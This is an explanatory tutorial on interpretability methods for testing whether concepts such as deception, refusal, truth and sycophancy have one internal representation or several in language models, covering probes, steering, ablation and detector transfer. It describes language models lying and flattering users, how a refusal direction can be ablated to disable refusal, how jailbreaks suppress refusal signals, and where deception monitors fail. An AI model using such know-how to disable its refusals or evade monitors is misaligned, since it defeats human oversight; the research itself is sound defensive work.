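# Testing whether a behavioral concept has one internal representation or several

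## What it means for a concept to have one internal representation or several

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers search these numbers for patterns that correspond to concepts people have words for, such as truth, deception, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Such a pattern is an internal representation of the concept. A concept with a single name may have more than one representation. For example, "deception" covers both lying on instruction and lying to please a user, and the numbers a model computes in the two cases could have a great deal in common or almost nothing.

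The dispute began with two reports of a single representation. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a direction for the truth of simple factual statements in the larger LLaMA-2 models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one for refusal in 13 open chat models. Later work found several directions for each concept. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reported this for truth in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, and Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) reported it for refusal in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. The question is still open. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on three tasks and found them nearly unrelated in most of its five models, while *Rift* (2026) reports that deception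 has a largely shared geometry across models, prompt formats and languages.

These results conflict less than their titles suggest, because they often answer different questions. Seeing that takes some vocabulary.

### Six activations and a direction

A model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer revises that token's list of numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used in many of these studies, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, which makes it a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. For an example that is easier to picture, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and someone has collected the activations at the last token of six answers, three of them lies.

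| Answer | Activation | Score, difference of means | Score, trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | (5, 5) | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Lie | (6, 8) | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Lie | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Honest | (4, 1) | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Honest | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Honest | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The activations for lies average (4, 5), and those for honest answers average (1, 1). Subtracting the honest average from the lie average gives the *difference of means*, (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives a *direction*, r = (0.6, 0.8), which defines a line through the space with lies toward one end. The *score* of an activation is its position along that line, here 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second.

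Researchers mostly grade a detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The table contains nine pairs of a lie and an honest answer. The lie scores higher in all but one, where the lie scores 2.2 and the honest answer 3.2, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the detector separates the two groups almost perfectly but scores the negative examples higher.

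A *linear probe* also multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, but training picks the weights that best separate the labels. In the example, weights of 0.2 and 1 with a cut-off of 2 classify all six answers correctly. The probe's direction is about 26 degrees away from the difference of means, so two different directions both detect lies in the same data. A direction that detects a concept better does not necessarily describe it better, because training can tilt a probe away from the concept's own direction to avoid interference from another feature. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means directions detected about as accurately as trained ones but had more influence on the model's output in seven of eight conditions.

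Steering and ablation change the activations while the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction, giving x′ = x + αr. With α = 5, the honest activation (0, 0) moves to (3, 4) and its score rises from 0 to 5. *Ablation* removes the part of the activation along the direction, giving x′ = x − (x·r)r. The lie at (5, 5) has a score of 7, so ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. The experimenter then lets the model continue and checks whether its behavior has changed. Arditi and colleagues based their claim on both operations, finding that models stopped refusing harmful requests when the direction was ablated and refused harmless ones when it was added.

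All of these tools depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to lines or flat subspaces. They could all miss a concept that a model encodes along a curve.

### Five ways to lay out a concept

Suppose the same experimenter now collects a second variant, in which the model lies to please the user, and computes the difference of means between these lies and honest answers. The experimenter can compare the resulting direction with the first using the *cosine* of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

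If the second variant gives (6, 8), it lies on the same line as (3, 4), but twice as far from the origin. This *one-direction* layout is the most convenient for a monitor, which is a detector that checks activations while the model is in use. A monitor trained on any one variant works on the rest, perhaps with an adjusted cut-off. Correction is equally simple, since ablating one direction works for every variant. The layout also helps attackers. Arditi and colleagues used their refusal direction to make a small edit to the model's weights that disables refusal.

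A *cone* is the set of all mixtures λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ of perpendicular directions b₁ to bₖ in which no λ is negative. Wollschläger and colleagues introduced the idea for refusal. If every mixture has the same effect on the behavior, the whole cone represents the concept. On the two-number graph, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would span the upper right quarter, and steering toward any point in that quarter would produce lies. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for cones of one to five dimensions behind "Yes" and "No" answers to simple factual statements. They ablated directions sampled at random from each cone and counted how many truthful answers became untruthful. In Qwen-2.5-7B, every answer flipped for cones of every dimension tested. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with one or two dimensions to 27% with five.

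When a concept is represented by a cone of directions, a low cosine between two directions doesn't prove that they represent different concepts, because two teams can find directions at right angles that both represent the same one. A cone also lets someone correcting the behavior choose the direction that does the least damage elsewhere, but someone protecting the behavior from tampering has to guard the whole region.

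The second variant might instead give (7, 1), which is (3, 4) plus (4, −3). This is a *shared direction with additions*: both kinds of lie contain the (3, 4) part, and lies told to please have an extra part at right angles to it. The cosine between the two variants is 0.71. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a similar relationship in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where the directions for instructed and uninstructed deception had a cosine of about 0.5, compared with 0.01 by chance. For truth, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific directions coexist. When variants are related this way, a detector trained on one variant will mix the shared part with the part specific to that variant, and the more it relies on the specific part, the less accurate it will be on other variants. Someone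 building a monitor therefore wants only the shared part. The same part may not suit a correction, since Ying and colleagues suspect that general directions are more useful for monitoring than for steering.

Suppose, finally, that the second variant gives (4, −3) alone. This is at right angles to (3, 4), so a detector built on ordinary lies gives lies told to please the same average score as honest answers. These are *unrelated directions under one label*. A monitor needs a detector for each variant and can't be relied on to catch a variant that nobody thought to collect. Fixing one behavior leaves the others unchanged. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) argues that sycophancy fits this case. It separates agreement with a user's false claim from exaggerated praise of the user, and reports that the two directions stay close to right angles (cosine below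 0.2) at every layer.

The last two layouts are easy to confuse in practice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. Using the best single probe for all cases raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while using the best probe for each type of deception, chosen with hindsight, raised it by 0.108. This is good evidence for matching a monitor to the expected threat. But the types may still have something in common, since specialised detectors would also do better if each type added its own component to a shared direction.

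In the fifth layout, *successive stages*, one representation follows another. A model might first represent a request as harmful and then, in a separate step, refuse it. Because models mostly refuse harmful requests, a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts could belong to either step. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) reports that the two signals appear at different tokens of the prompt. It also reports that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harm signal intact. A monitor for such jailbreaks should therefore track the harm signal, and a correction would have to repair the link between the two steps.

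A model could combine these. For example, a stage could have its own cone, and four out of five variants could share a direction.

### Present, shared, used

Researchers in this area tend to conflate three questions: whether the information is present in the activations, whether one direction carries it in every variant, and whether the model uses that direction when it produces its output.

Probing tests whether a concept is present in the activations. A probe that works on fresh examples shows that the label can be recovered from them, although *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score highly by memorising which words go with which label. Finding that a concept is present does not show whether its variants share a representation. In the layout with (3, 4) and (4, −3), a separate probe for each variant could be perfect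 on its own variant and useless on the other. A test for sharing has to try the same direction on several variants.

Use is the hardest of the three to establish. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained models to close nested brackets in the right order, a task in which the experimenter knows exactly what a solution needs. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but ablating the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Accuracy fell by 0.97, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they blocked attention (the mechanism that carries information between tokens) from a closing bracket to its matching opener. Further interventions suggested that the depth information helps to direct this attention. The models had only two layers, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

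A full-sized language model can show the same gap. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of a country that does not exist. From layer 5 onward, a probe told real from invented with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet steering along the difference of means made the model fabricate more answers instead of declining. A second detector, built from the model's output vocabulary, worked about as well as the first, and the cosine between the two was 0.11. Since two nearly perpendicular directions can both detect invented things, finding one that does is only weak evidence that the model relies on it.

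Activations can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing the activations of certain middle-layer tokens changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those tokens. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the activations at that point.

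### "A shared direction exists" and "nothing else exists"

Showing that a shared direction exists requires finding one that separates lies from honest answers in every variant tested. One such direction is enough, even if many variants failed to transfer to one another beforehand. Finding it doesn't show that it is the only direction, because an experiment with one direction can't rule out all the others.

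The experiments of Arditi and colleagues show that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off for the prompts they used. The phrase "mediated by a single direction" can suggest that refusal has only one representation, but other directions might have the same effect, and other kinds of refusal might depend on something else. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives a clearer example in its study of the language in which a model replies. Adding one direction reliably changed the output language, while removing it often had a strong effect but never completely erased the model's language identity. The paper concludes that the direction is one useful part of a broader representation.

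Ying and colleagues point out that a probe's failure on a new variant doesn't rule out a general direction, because the training data may have missed it. Success on every variant also doesn't rule out specific directions alongside the general one. The (7, 1) example has a general direction, (3, 4), which separates both kinds of lie from honest answers, and a specific one, (4, −3), which picks out only the lies told to please.

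### Where one looks, and what counts as the concept

An answer also holds only for a particular place in a particular model, and the layer matters most. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared Qwen3-30B's agreement with users who were right and with users who were wrong. In the early layers, the directions for these two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, and from layer 30 the directions moved partly back together. A study would therefore have reported one representation of agreement if it had tested only layer 5, and two if it had tested only layer 25.

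Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the direction representing truth also changes with depth in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements. In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always ranked true statements below false ones. In the middle layers the same kind of probe transferred well. Earlier work had located truth in a two-dimensional subspace at layer 12, with one direction that reverses under negation and one that does not. Poulis and colleagues interpret layer 12 as partway through a transition, because the reversing direction dominates before that layer and fades after it. The angle between harmfulness and refusal also changes with depth, according to *HARC* (2026).

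The choice of token can matter as much. In Luikham's experiment, the directions for instructed and uninstructed fabrication had a cosine similarity of 0.52 when he averaged over the response tokens, but 0.05 at the last prompt token, in the same model and layer. The last prompt token gave the best steering directions, even though a probe for uninstructed deception did barely better than chance there.

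Whether a concept has one representation or several can also depend on the model. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separate along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but along a common direction in the 70-billion version. Later training can also change how a model represents a concept. Ying and colleagues trained probes on other kinds of truth, and these detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports that refusal depends on a narrow harm signal in the OLMo-3 family and on broader moral content in the Llama family.

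Some of the disagreement comes from how finely people divide the concept. Marks and Tegmark restricted "truth" to simple, uncontroversial statements of fact, leaving out deception and the correctness of answers to questions. Azizian and colleagues studied the correctness of a model's own answers to questions, from trivia to school mathematics. Both papers have "truth" in the title, but they studied different things, so both can be right. Luikham's data show the effect of a finer division within one model. Probes trained on instructed deception could tell uninstructed deception from honesty with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of up to 0.89. When they had to distinguish honest answers, fabrications and omissions, they did no better than chance. Whether deception "transfers" between the two settings therefore depends on whether the labels distinguish two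 kinds of answer or three.

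## Choosing examples and baselines before running any test

The choice of examples can determine an experiment's result before anyone trains a probe. One experiment in *Rift* tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, represents lies about geography, science and history in the same way. For 12 facts from each subject, the author collected an honest answer and a lie, then trained a probe on each subject and tested it on all three. The scores form a *transfer matrix*, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set, and all nine AUROCs were 1.000.

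A single shared direction for deception would produce this matrix, but so would a probe that only detected the prompt template. The datasets covered different subjects, but in all of them every lie followed a prompt that proposed a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. As the paper acknowledges, the probe may have learned this difference in prompts instead of deception.

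A later experiment in the same paper changed the template. Probes trained on lies from a fiction game were tested on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. The mean AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. This is better evidence that the two kinds of lie share something, although both still came from a game. The drop from 1.000 doesn't measure the template's contribution, because the two experiments also encoded the activations differently.

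### Step 1: write down the variants and the possible answers

An experimenter should first list the variants and say what counts as an example of each. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why this is hard for deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be following a reflex, with no aim of misleading her. A model playing a secret agent who hides a security breach may be writing fiction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered such a prompt with stage directions. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim, so it may not have been lying.

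A dataset that mixes such cases may yield several directions simply because it contains several behaviors. Researchers should either treat the cases as separate variants or define the concept clearly enough to settle which ones belong. For example, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the statement suits a character the model is playing. One can dispute that definition, but it makes clear what the probe should detect.

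The experimenter should also write down which results would count as one representation and which as several. With two variants, the result might count as one representation if a probe trained on either variant detects the other much better than a baseline that uses only the wording. It might count as several if each probe works on fresh examples of its own variant but does no better than that baseline on the other. Any other result, such as when only one probe transfers, would count as undecided. A finding of several representations would still be provisional, because a probe can miss a shared direction.

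### Step 2: vary the features independently

Take an invented concept, *lowballing*: giving a number that is lower than the one the model knows to be right. The obvious dataset tells the model to lowball in half of the prompts and to be accurate in the other half. Asked how many legs a spider has, the model answers six in the first case and eight in the second. The instruction then predicts the label perfectly. A better dataset crosses the two:

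| | Told to be accurate | Told to go low |
|---|---|---|
| **Lowball answer** | "A spider has six legs." | "A spider has six legs." |
| **Accurate answer** | "A spider has eight legs." | "A spider has eight legs." |

The model will rarely disobey on its own, so the experimenter writes the answers for the top-left and bottom-right cells and records the model's activations as it reads them. With 100 questions, the grid has 400 examples. A detector that responded only to the instruction to go low would have an AUROC of 1.0 on the obvious dataset, which contains only the other two cells. On the full grid, its AUROC would be 0.5, because that instruction accompanies half of the lowball answers and half of the accurate ones.

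Other cues need the same treatment. If "six" appeared only in lowball answers, a probe could learn to detect the word, so some questions should be about insects, for which six is accurate. Every topic should have examples in all four cells, and no question should appear in both the training and the test data. Because the model didn't generate the written-in answers, the finished probe is also worth testing on answers the model gave unprompted.

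Experiments by von Klinski and colleagues show why both columns matter. The researchers had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and collected truthful answers under an ordinary assistant prompt. The prompt alone therefore revealed the label, and most earlier lie detectors had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers put both kinds of answer under the character's prompt, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328. A third detector, whose training data already paired truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt, fell only from 0.906 to 0.901.

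This second design covers only the right-hand column of the grid, where truthful answers always disobey, so a detector that tracks obedience would rank false answers above truthful ones. To test for this, the researchers asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, then supplied the right answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier detectors scored below chance. A new probe, trained partly on examples in which the correct answer broke an instruction, scored 1.000 on this test and 0.976 under the characters' prompts. The first score is unsurprising because the probe's training data targeted the obedience cue. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, one older detector was nearly perfect on all three of the paper's tests for misleading cues, yet scored 0.171 when both answers shared a character's prompt.

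Researchers who rely on existing datasets can fill the grid by rewriting examples. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) did this for models' supposed ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The usual comparison sets benchmark questions against chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions, and lines from a dialogue benchmark as a stand-in for conversational tests. A probe trained on the usual comparison labelled 94.5% of the rewritten chat messages as tests. Training on all four cells cut this to 7.2%. However, both ordinary-use cells came from the same collection of chats, so the second probe may have learned to recognise that collection.

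Length is another common cue. Devbunova sorted the texts into 30 length bands and drew equal numbers of chat messages and benchmark questions from each. *Rift* instead padded the honest prompts with filler until they were as long as the lie prompts, which made the filler itself a cue because only honest prompts contained it. With padding, transfer between languages stayed at 1.000, but transfer from Qwen to another model, Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. *Rift* could not determine whether the drop came from removing the length difference or from adding the filler.

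If two features always coincide in a dataset, statistical correction can't separate their effects. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish three types of reasoning, each taken from a different benchmark. The probe's accuracy was 100%, and it fell to chance when they removed information about the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length from the activations. They concluded that the probe had detected only format. But removing information about the benchmark also removed information about the type of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning.

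Finally, lowballing requires that the model know the right number. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question under the ordinary assistant prompt and dropped the questions on which the model's answers disagreed with the facts. *Rift* kept only facts that the model stated correctly when asked plainly and lied about in the game, which left 18 of 30 in one experiment. Such filtering tends to select easy facts, so the results may not extend to facts a model only partly knows. It also works only if the model still believes the fact under the second prompt, which the Gemini example puts in doubt.

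### Instructed and spontaneous examples

Instructed behavior is easy to collect and label. Luikham labelled a response as deceptive if the prompt had asked for deception. These labels only record the instruction, so they are wrong whenever the model disobeys. To get spontaneous deception, he gave the model a motive, such as heavy fines if it reported a factory accident, and had another language model judge the responses. In a sample of 120, the judge agreed with a human on 85% of ratings for fabrication and 82% for omission. One of its recurring errors was to mark responses as omissions for leaving out details that the user didn't need.

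Noisy labels also limit the score that any detector can reach. If a judge mislabels a random 10% of each class, a perfect detector will have an accuracy of only 0.90, and an experimenter could mistake the shortfall for a missing representation. Comparing prompt-labelled with judge-labelled data therefore changes the label noise as well as the kind of deception. Luikham suggests that the noisier labels may be one reason why his probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way. Having the same judge label both sets would remove this difference. If labels are instead based on a model's written reasoning, any deception that the model doesn't write down is labelled as honesty, as Smith and colleagues point out.

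Instructed and spontaneous behavior can also differ in how hard they are to detect. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the chance that a detector scored a lie above a truthful response to the same prompt was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies and 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous ones. The paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence of a broken detector, because the missed lies were subtle. A fair comparison would include subtle instructed lies. It would also report the two scores separately, since only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive responses were spontaneous, too few to affect an overall score much.

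### Step 3: compute a text-only floor for every transfer

A *text-only floor* is the score that a simple classifier reaches from the wording alone, without the model's activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets it against a *ceiling*, the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and a probe's normalized score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

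normalized score = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe's score within one dataset should be compared with a text classifier's score on that dataset. For a transfer score, the experimenter trains the text classifier on the same source data as the probe and tests it on the same target data. Garg did this for Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, using short sequences of words and letters as the classifier's input. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of the published probes for two sizes of LLaMA-2.

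| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations, plain and negated | Negated Spanish–English translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City locations | Negated city locations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the probes are almost perfect even though the wording has no predictive value. With the ceiling set to 1, the smaller model's normalized score in the first row is (0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.92. These transfers are good evidence that the probes detect something beyond surface wording.

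The last row shows a cue that reverses. "Eighty is larger than sixty" is true, so a text classifier learns to associate "eighty is" with truth. "Eighty is smaller than sixty" is false, and the classifier gets every such statement wrong. The formula doesn't apply here because it would give the 70B model 55% of the headroom for a score barely better than guessing. The 13B model's score of 0.07 is close to what reversed wording would produce. Marks and Tegmark's finding that this model separates the two kinds of comparison along opposite directions could therefore reflect number words rather than truth. Tests within each number dataset can't rule this out, because a classifier using wording alone scores 0.99 on one and 0.97 on the other.

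The floor of 0.35 has another cause. The negated set repeats every city and country from the plain set with the label flipped, so a classifier that had memorised the pairs got them wrong. A linear text classifier that had learned almost nothing from the pairs scored 0.47, so it is worth trying more than one text classifier and keeping each fact on one side of the split.

A floor can also change how we interpret a modest drop. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests in four model families. On their original dataset, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, and the text-only floor was 0.728. On an independent dataset, the probes had AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840, and the floor was 0.640. By Garg's formula, with a ceiling of 1, the probes closed 55% to 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling on the original dataset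 but 8% to 56% on the independent one, so for the weakest probe almost nothing beyond the wording transferred.

When the wording alone predicts the label very well, a high probe score is weak evidence that the model represents the concept. Garg found that published probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 0.94 to 0.98, while a baseline using only the wording scored 0.92 to 0.98. The model may well represent these attributes, but the data can't show it. Sycophancy data can have the same problem. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a text classifier that came within 0.01 to 0.08 of the activation probes. In the fiction-game experiment, a search for the game's opening words would have separated the classes perfectly, so no probe could have done better.

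Beating the floor shows only that the activations carry information beyond simple wording. That information could be about obedience or topic, so the floor doesn't replace the grid. A better text classifier could also raise the floor. A complementary check removes the concept and keeps the phrasing. In one comparison in *False Sense of Security* (2025), the accuracy of probes for harmful requests fell from at least 99% to between 18% and 37% on prompts with the malicious content removed. The paper concludes that the probes had learned typical phrasings and trigger words.

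### Step 4: add controls, and fix the layer and token

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise a small dataset. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by giving every word a random part of speech, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and subtracting the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real labels was much weaker evidence about the activations.

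*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that such random labels can create a trivial task that looks nothing like language. One remedy is to shuffle the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels within each position, because an activation's position helped predict whether the model would succeed. This kept the link between position and success but removed any other link between activations and labels, and all 50 probes trained on the real labels still beat their controls. In the lowballing grid, the equivalent is to shuffle labels separately under each instruction.

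Repeated shuffling gives a p-value. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a version that refits the probe after each shuffle and records its largest margin over a simple baseline at any layer. If b of B shuffles match or beat the real margin, then p = (1 + b) / (1 + B). For example, if four of 999 shuffles do so, p is 0.005. A small p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the probe may still rely on a misleading cue. Sahoo and colleagues' probe for types of reasoning passed a shuffling test with p below 0.0002.

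For steering, the corresponding control is a set of random directions of the same length. Steering with Luikham's two fabrication directions turned 97% and 86% of fabricated answers honest, but random directions did so 35% of the time on average, so 35% is the proper baseline. Sahoo and colleagues compared their steering direction with 20 random ones and obtained p = 0.286, so by the same formula, five of the 20 did at least as well. Luikham used only six random directions, so p could not have been lower than 1/7, or about 0.14. Another control repeats the whole analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), this eliminates some false discoveries in probing and makes many effects much smaller.

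Repeating the random split into training and test data shows how much a score varies by chance. Across three splits, Luikham's probes for instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with balanced accuracies of 0.873, 0.914 and 0.892, so a difference of 0.03 between two variants would mean little in such data. Angles between directions also vary from sample to sample.

The layer and token should be chosen before the final test, because the choice can decide the result. Luikham's transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception was at chance (0.500) at layers 20 and 25, but reached 0.638 at layer 30 and 0.873 at layer 35. He reported the combination of layer and tokens that transferred best, which probably overstates the transfer. The instructed data could not have guided the choice, since probes scored 1.000 on them at every layer tested. Von Klinski and colleagues had a similar problem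 with their usual rule, which was to take the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data. For two detectors the rule selected layers 4 and 5, so they used a separate role-play dataset to choose the layers for those detectors, which gave 22 and 36. It is safest to make the choice on a third dataset that contains neither the training variant nor the test variant.

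## Training detectors on one variant and testing them on another

After choosing the examples, controls and layer, an experimenter can train a probe on one variant and test it on another. If the probe still works, the variants share something that a linear classifier can detect. Neuroscientists use the same test on brain recordings. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, describe it as a test of abstraction, meaning whether a pattern of activity stays the same when the context changes. Neuroscientists have also identified several ways the test can mislead.

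### Building the matrix

The full test trains one probe per variant and tries each probe on every variant.

1. Divide each variant's examples into a training part and a test part. If the same question appears in two variants, put it in the same part in both, so that no probe meets a test question during training.
2. Cut the training parts to the same size and the same balance of positive and negative examples. A probe trained on 2,000 examples may transfer better than one trained on 200 for that reason alone.
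3. Train one probe per variant, with the same settings, layer and token rule (for instance, the average over the answer's tokens). If the probe rescales the activations, take the scale from the training variant and apply it unchanged elsewhere, as Yoo and Skapars did in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026).
4. Test every probe on the test part of every variant, including its own. The scores on its own variant form the diagonal of the matrix.
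5. Record the AUROC and also the balanced accuracy at the cut-off that the probe learned in training.

A probe can have a high AUROC on a new variant but low balanced accuracy. Suppose a probe flags any answer that scores above 2. In the new variant, lies score 7, 8 and 9, and honest answers score 4, 5 and 6. The AUROC is 1 because every lie scores higher than every honest answer, but the balanced accuracy is only 0.5 because the probe flags every answer. The probe's direction still separates lies from honest answers, but its cut-off is too low for the new variant. AUROC is therefore the better guide to whether variants share a direction, while someone deploying a monitor also needs to know the balanced accuracy.

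Each cell also needs a measure of uncertainty. If the scores carry no information about the label, the AUROC on n positive and m negative examples has a standard error of √((n + m + 1) / (12nm)). With 50 of each, that is 0.058, so about 95% of useless probes would have an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.61. With 500 of each, the range narrows to 0.46 to 0.54. For cells far from 0.5, the usual method is to resample the test questions many times and measure how much the AUROC varies. The repeated splits and text-only floors described earlier apply to every off-diagonal cell too.

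### Reading an invented matrix

Suppose that lowballing, the invented habit of giving numbers that are too low, has four variants:

- *Plain*: the user asks an ordinary question, and the experimenter writes in low and accurate answers.
- *Sales*: the model is selling a used car and has a motive to understate the mileage. The answers are its own, and a judge labels them.
- *Wish*: the user mentions hoping for a low number.
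- *Character*: the model plays someone who always goes low. The experimenter writes in both kinds of answer, so the accurate ones break character.

Each test part has 50 low and 50 accurate answers, and the AUROCs are as follows.

| Trained on | Plain | Sales | Wish | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| **Sales** | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| **Wish** | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
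| **Character** | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

The diagonal scores, from probes trained and tested on the same variant, show whether a probe can detect each variant at all. Here probes can detect all of them, though Sales is harder than the rest. If a diagonal score were 0.6, low scores elsewhere in its row and column would be little evidence that the variants have different representations.

Plain and Sales form a block, since each probe works on the other's examples. They share either a component of lowballing or a misleading cue. Transfer is stronger in one direction (0.95) than in the other (0.78). The noisier labels in Sales could produce this difference, so it doesn't show that Sales contains a more general form of lowballing.

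All the off-diagonal cells for Wish are within the range expected from chance. This would happen if Wish had an unrelated direction, but it could also happen if Wish shared a direction with the other variants that none of the probes found.

The AUROC of 0.22 from Plain to Character is nearly five standard errors below 0.5, so the probe carries information about Character, but with the sign reversed. It may partly detect answers that go against the prompt, which are the low ones in Plain and the accurate ones in Character. Multiplying the scores by −1 would give an AUROC of 0.78, but knowing to do this would require labelled examples from Character. The 0.35 and 0.36 are weaker evidence because, if the 12 off-diagonal cells were independent, chance alone would put at least one outside the 95% range almost half the time.

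### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues built a matrix like this for truth and lying. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and they repeated key tests on smaller Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Five of their datasets cover types of truth: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction (Frodo carried the One Ring) and ethical judgements. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims for each of the first four types, half of them false, and the researchers filtered them by hand. Some false claims add "not", while others change a quantity or swap a name, so a probe can't rely on one word. The ethical examples are short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset, and the model classifies each action as wrong or not wrong.

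The sixth dataset contains sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a case in which the same user, asking the same question, had stated the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

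It is less certain that every switch is a lie, because an expert's opinion can be a good reason to change one's mind. The 70B model switched in 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident. The results were similar when the researchers kept only examples in which the model had been confident, or only those in which it had been right. This makes persuasion a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

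In the seventh dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the response is a true or a false statement. The researchers labelled the true statements as lies because the false ones follow the instruction.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on fresh examples of the type it was trained on. Probes trained on one type of truth also transferred well to the others, and the probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. These truth probes scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. A probe trained on sycophantic lies had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitions, and the one trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the types of truth.

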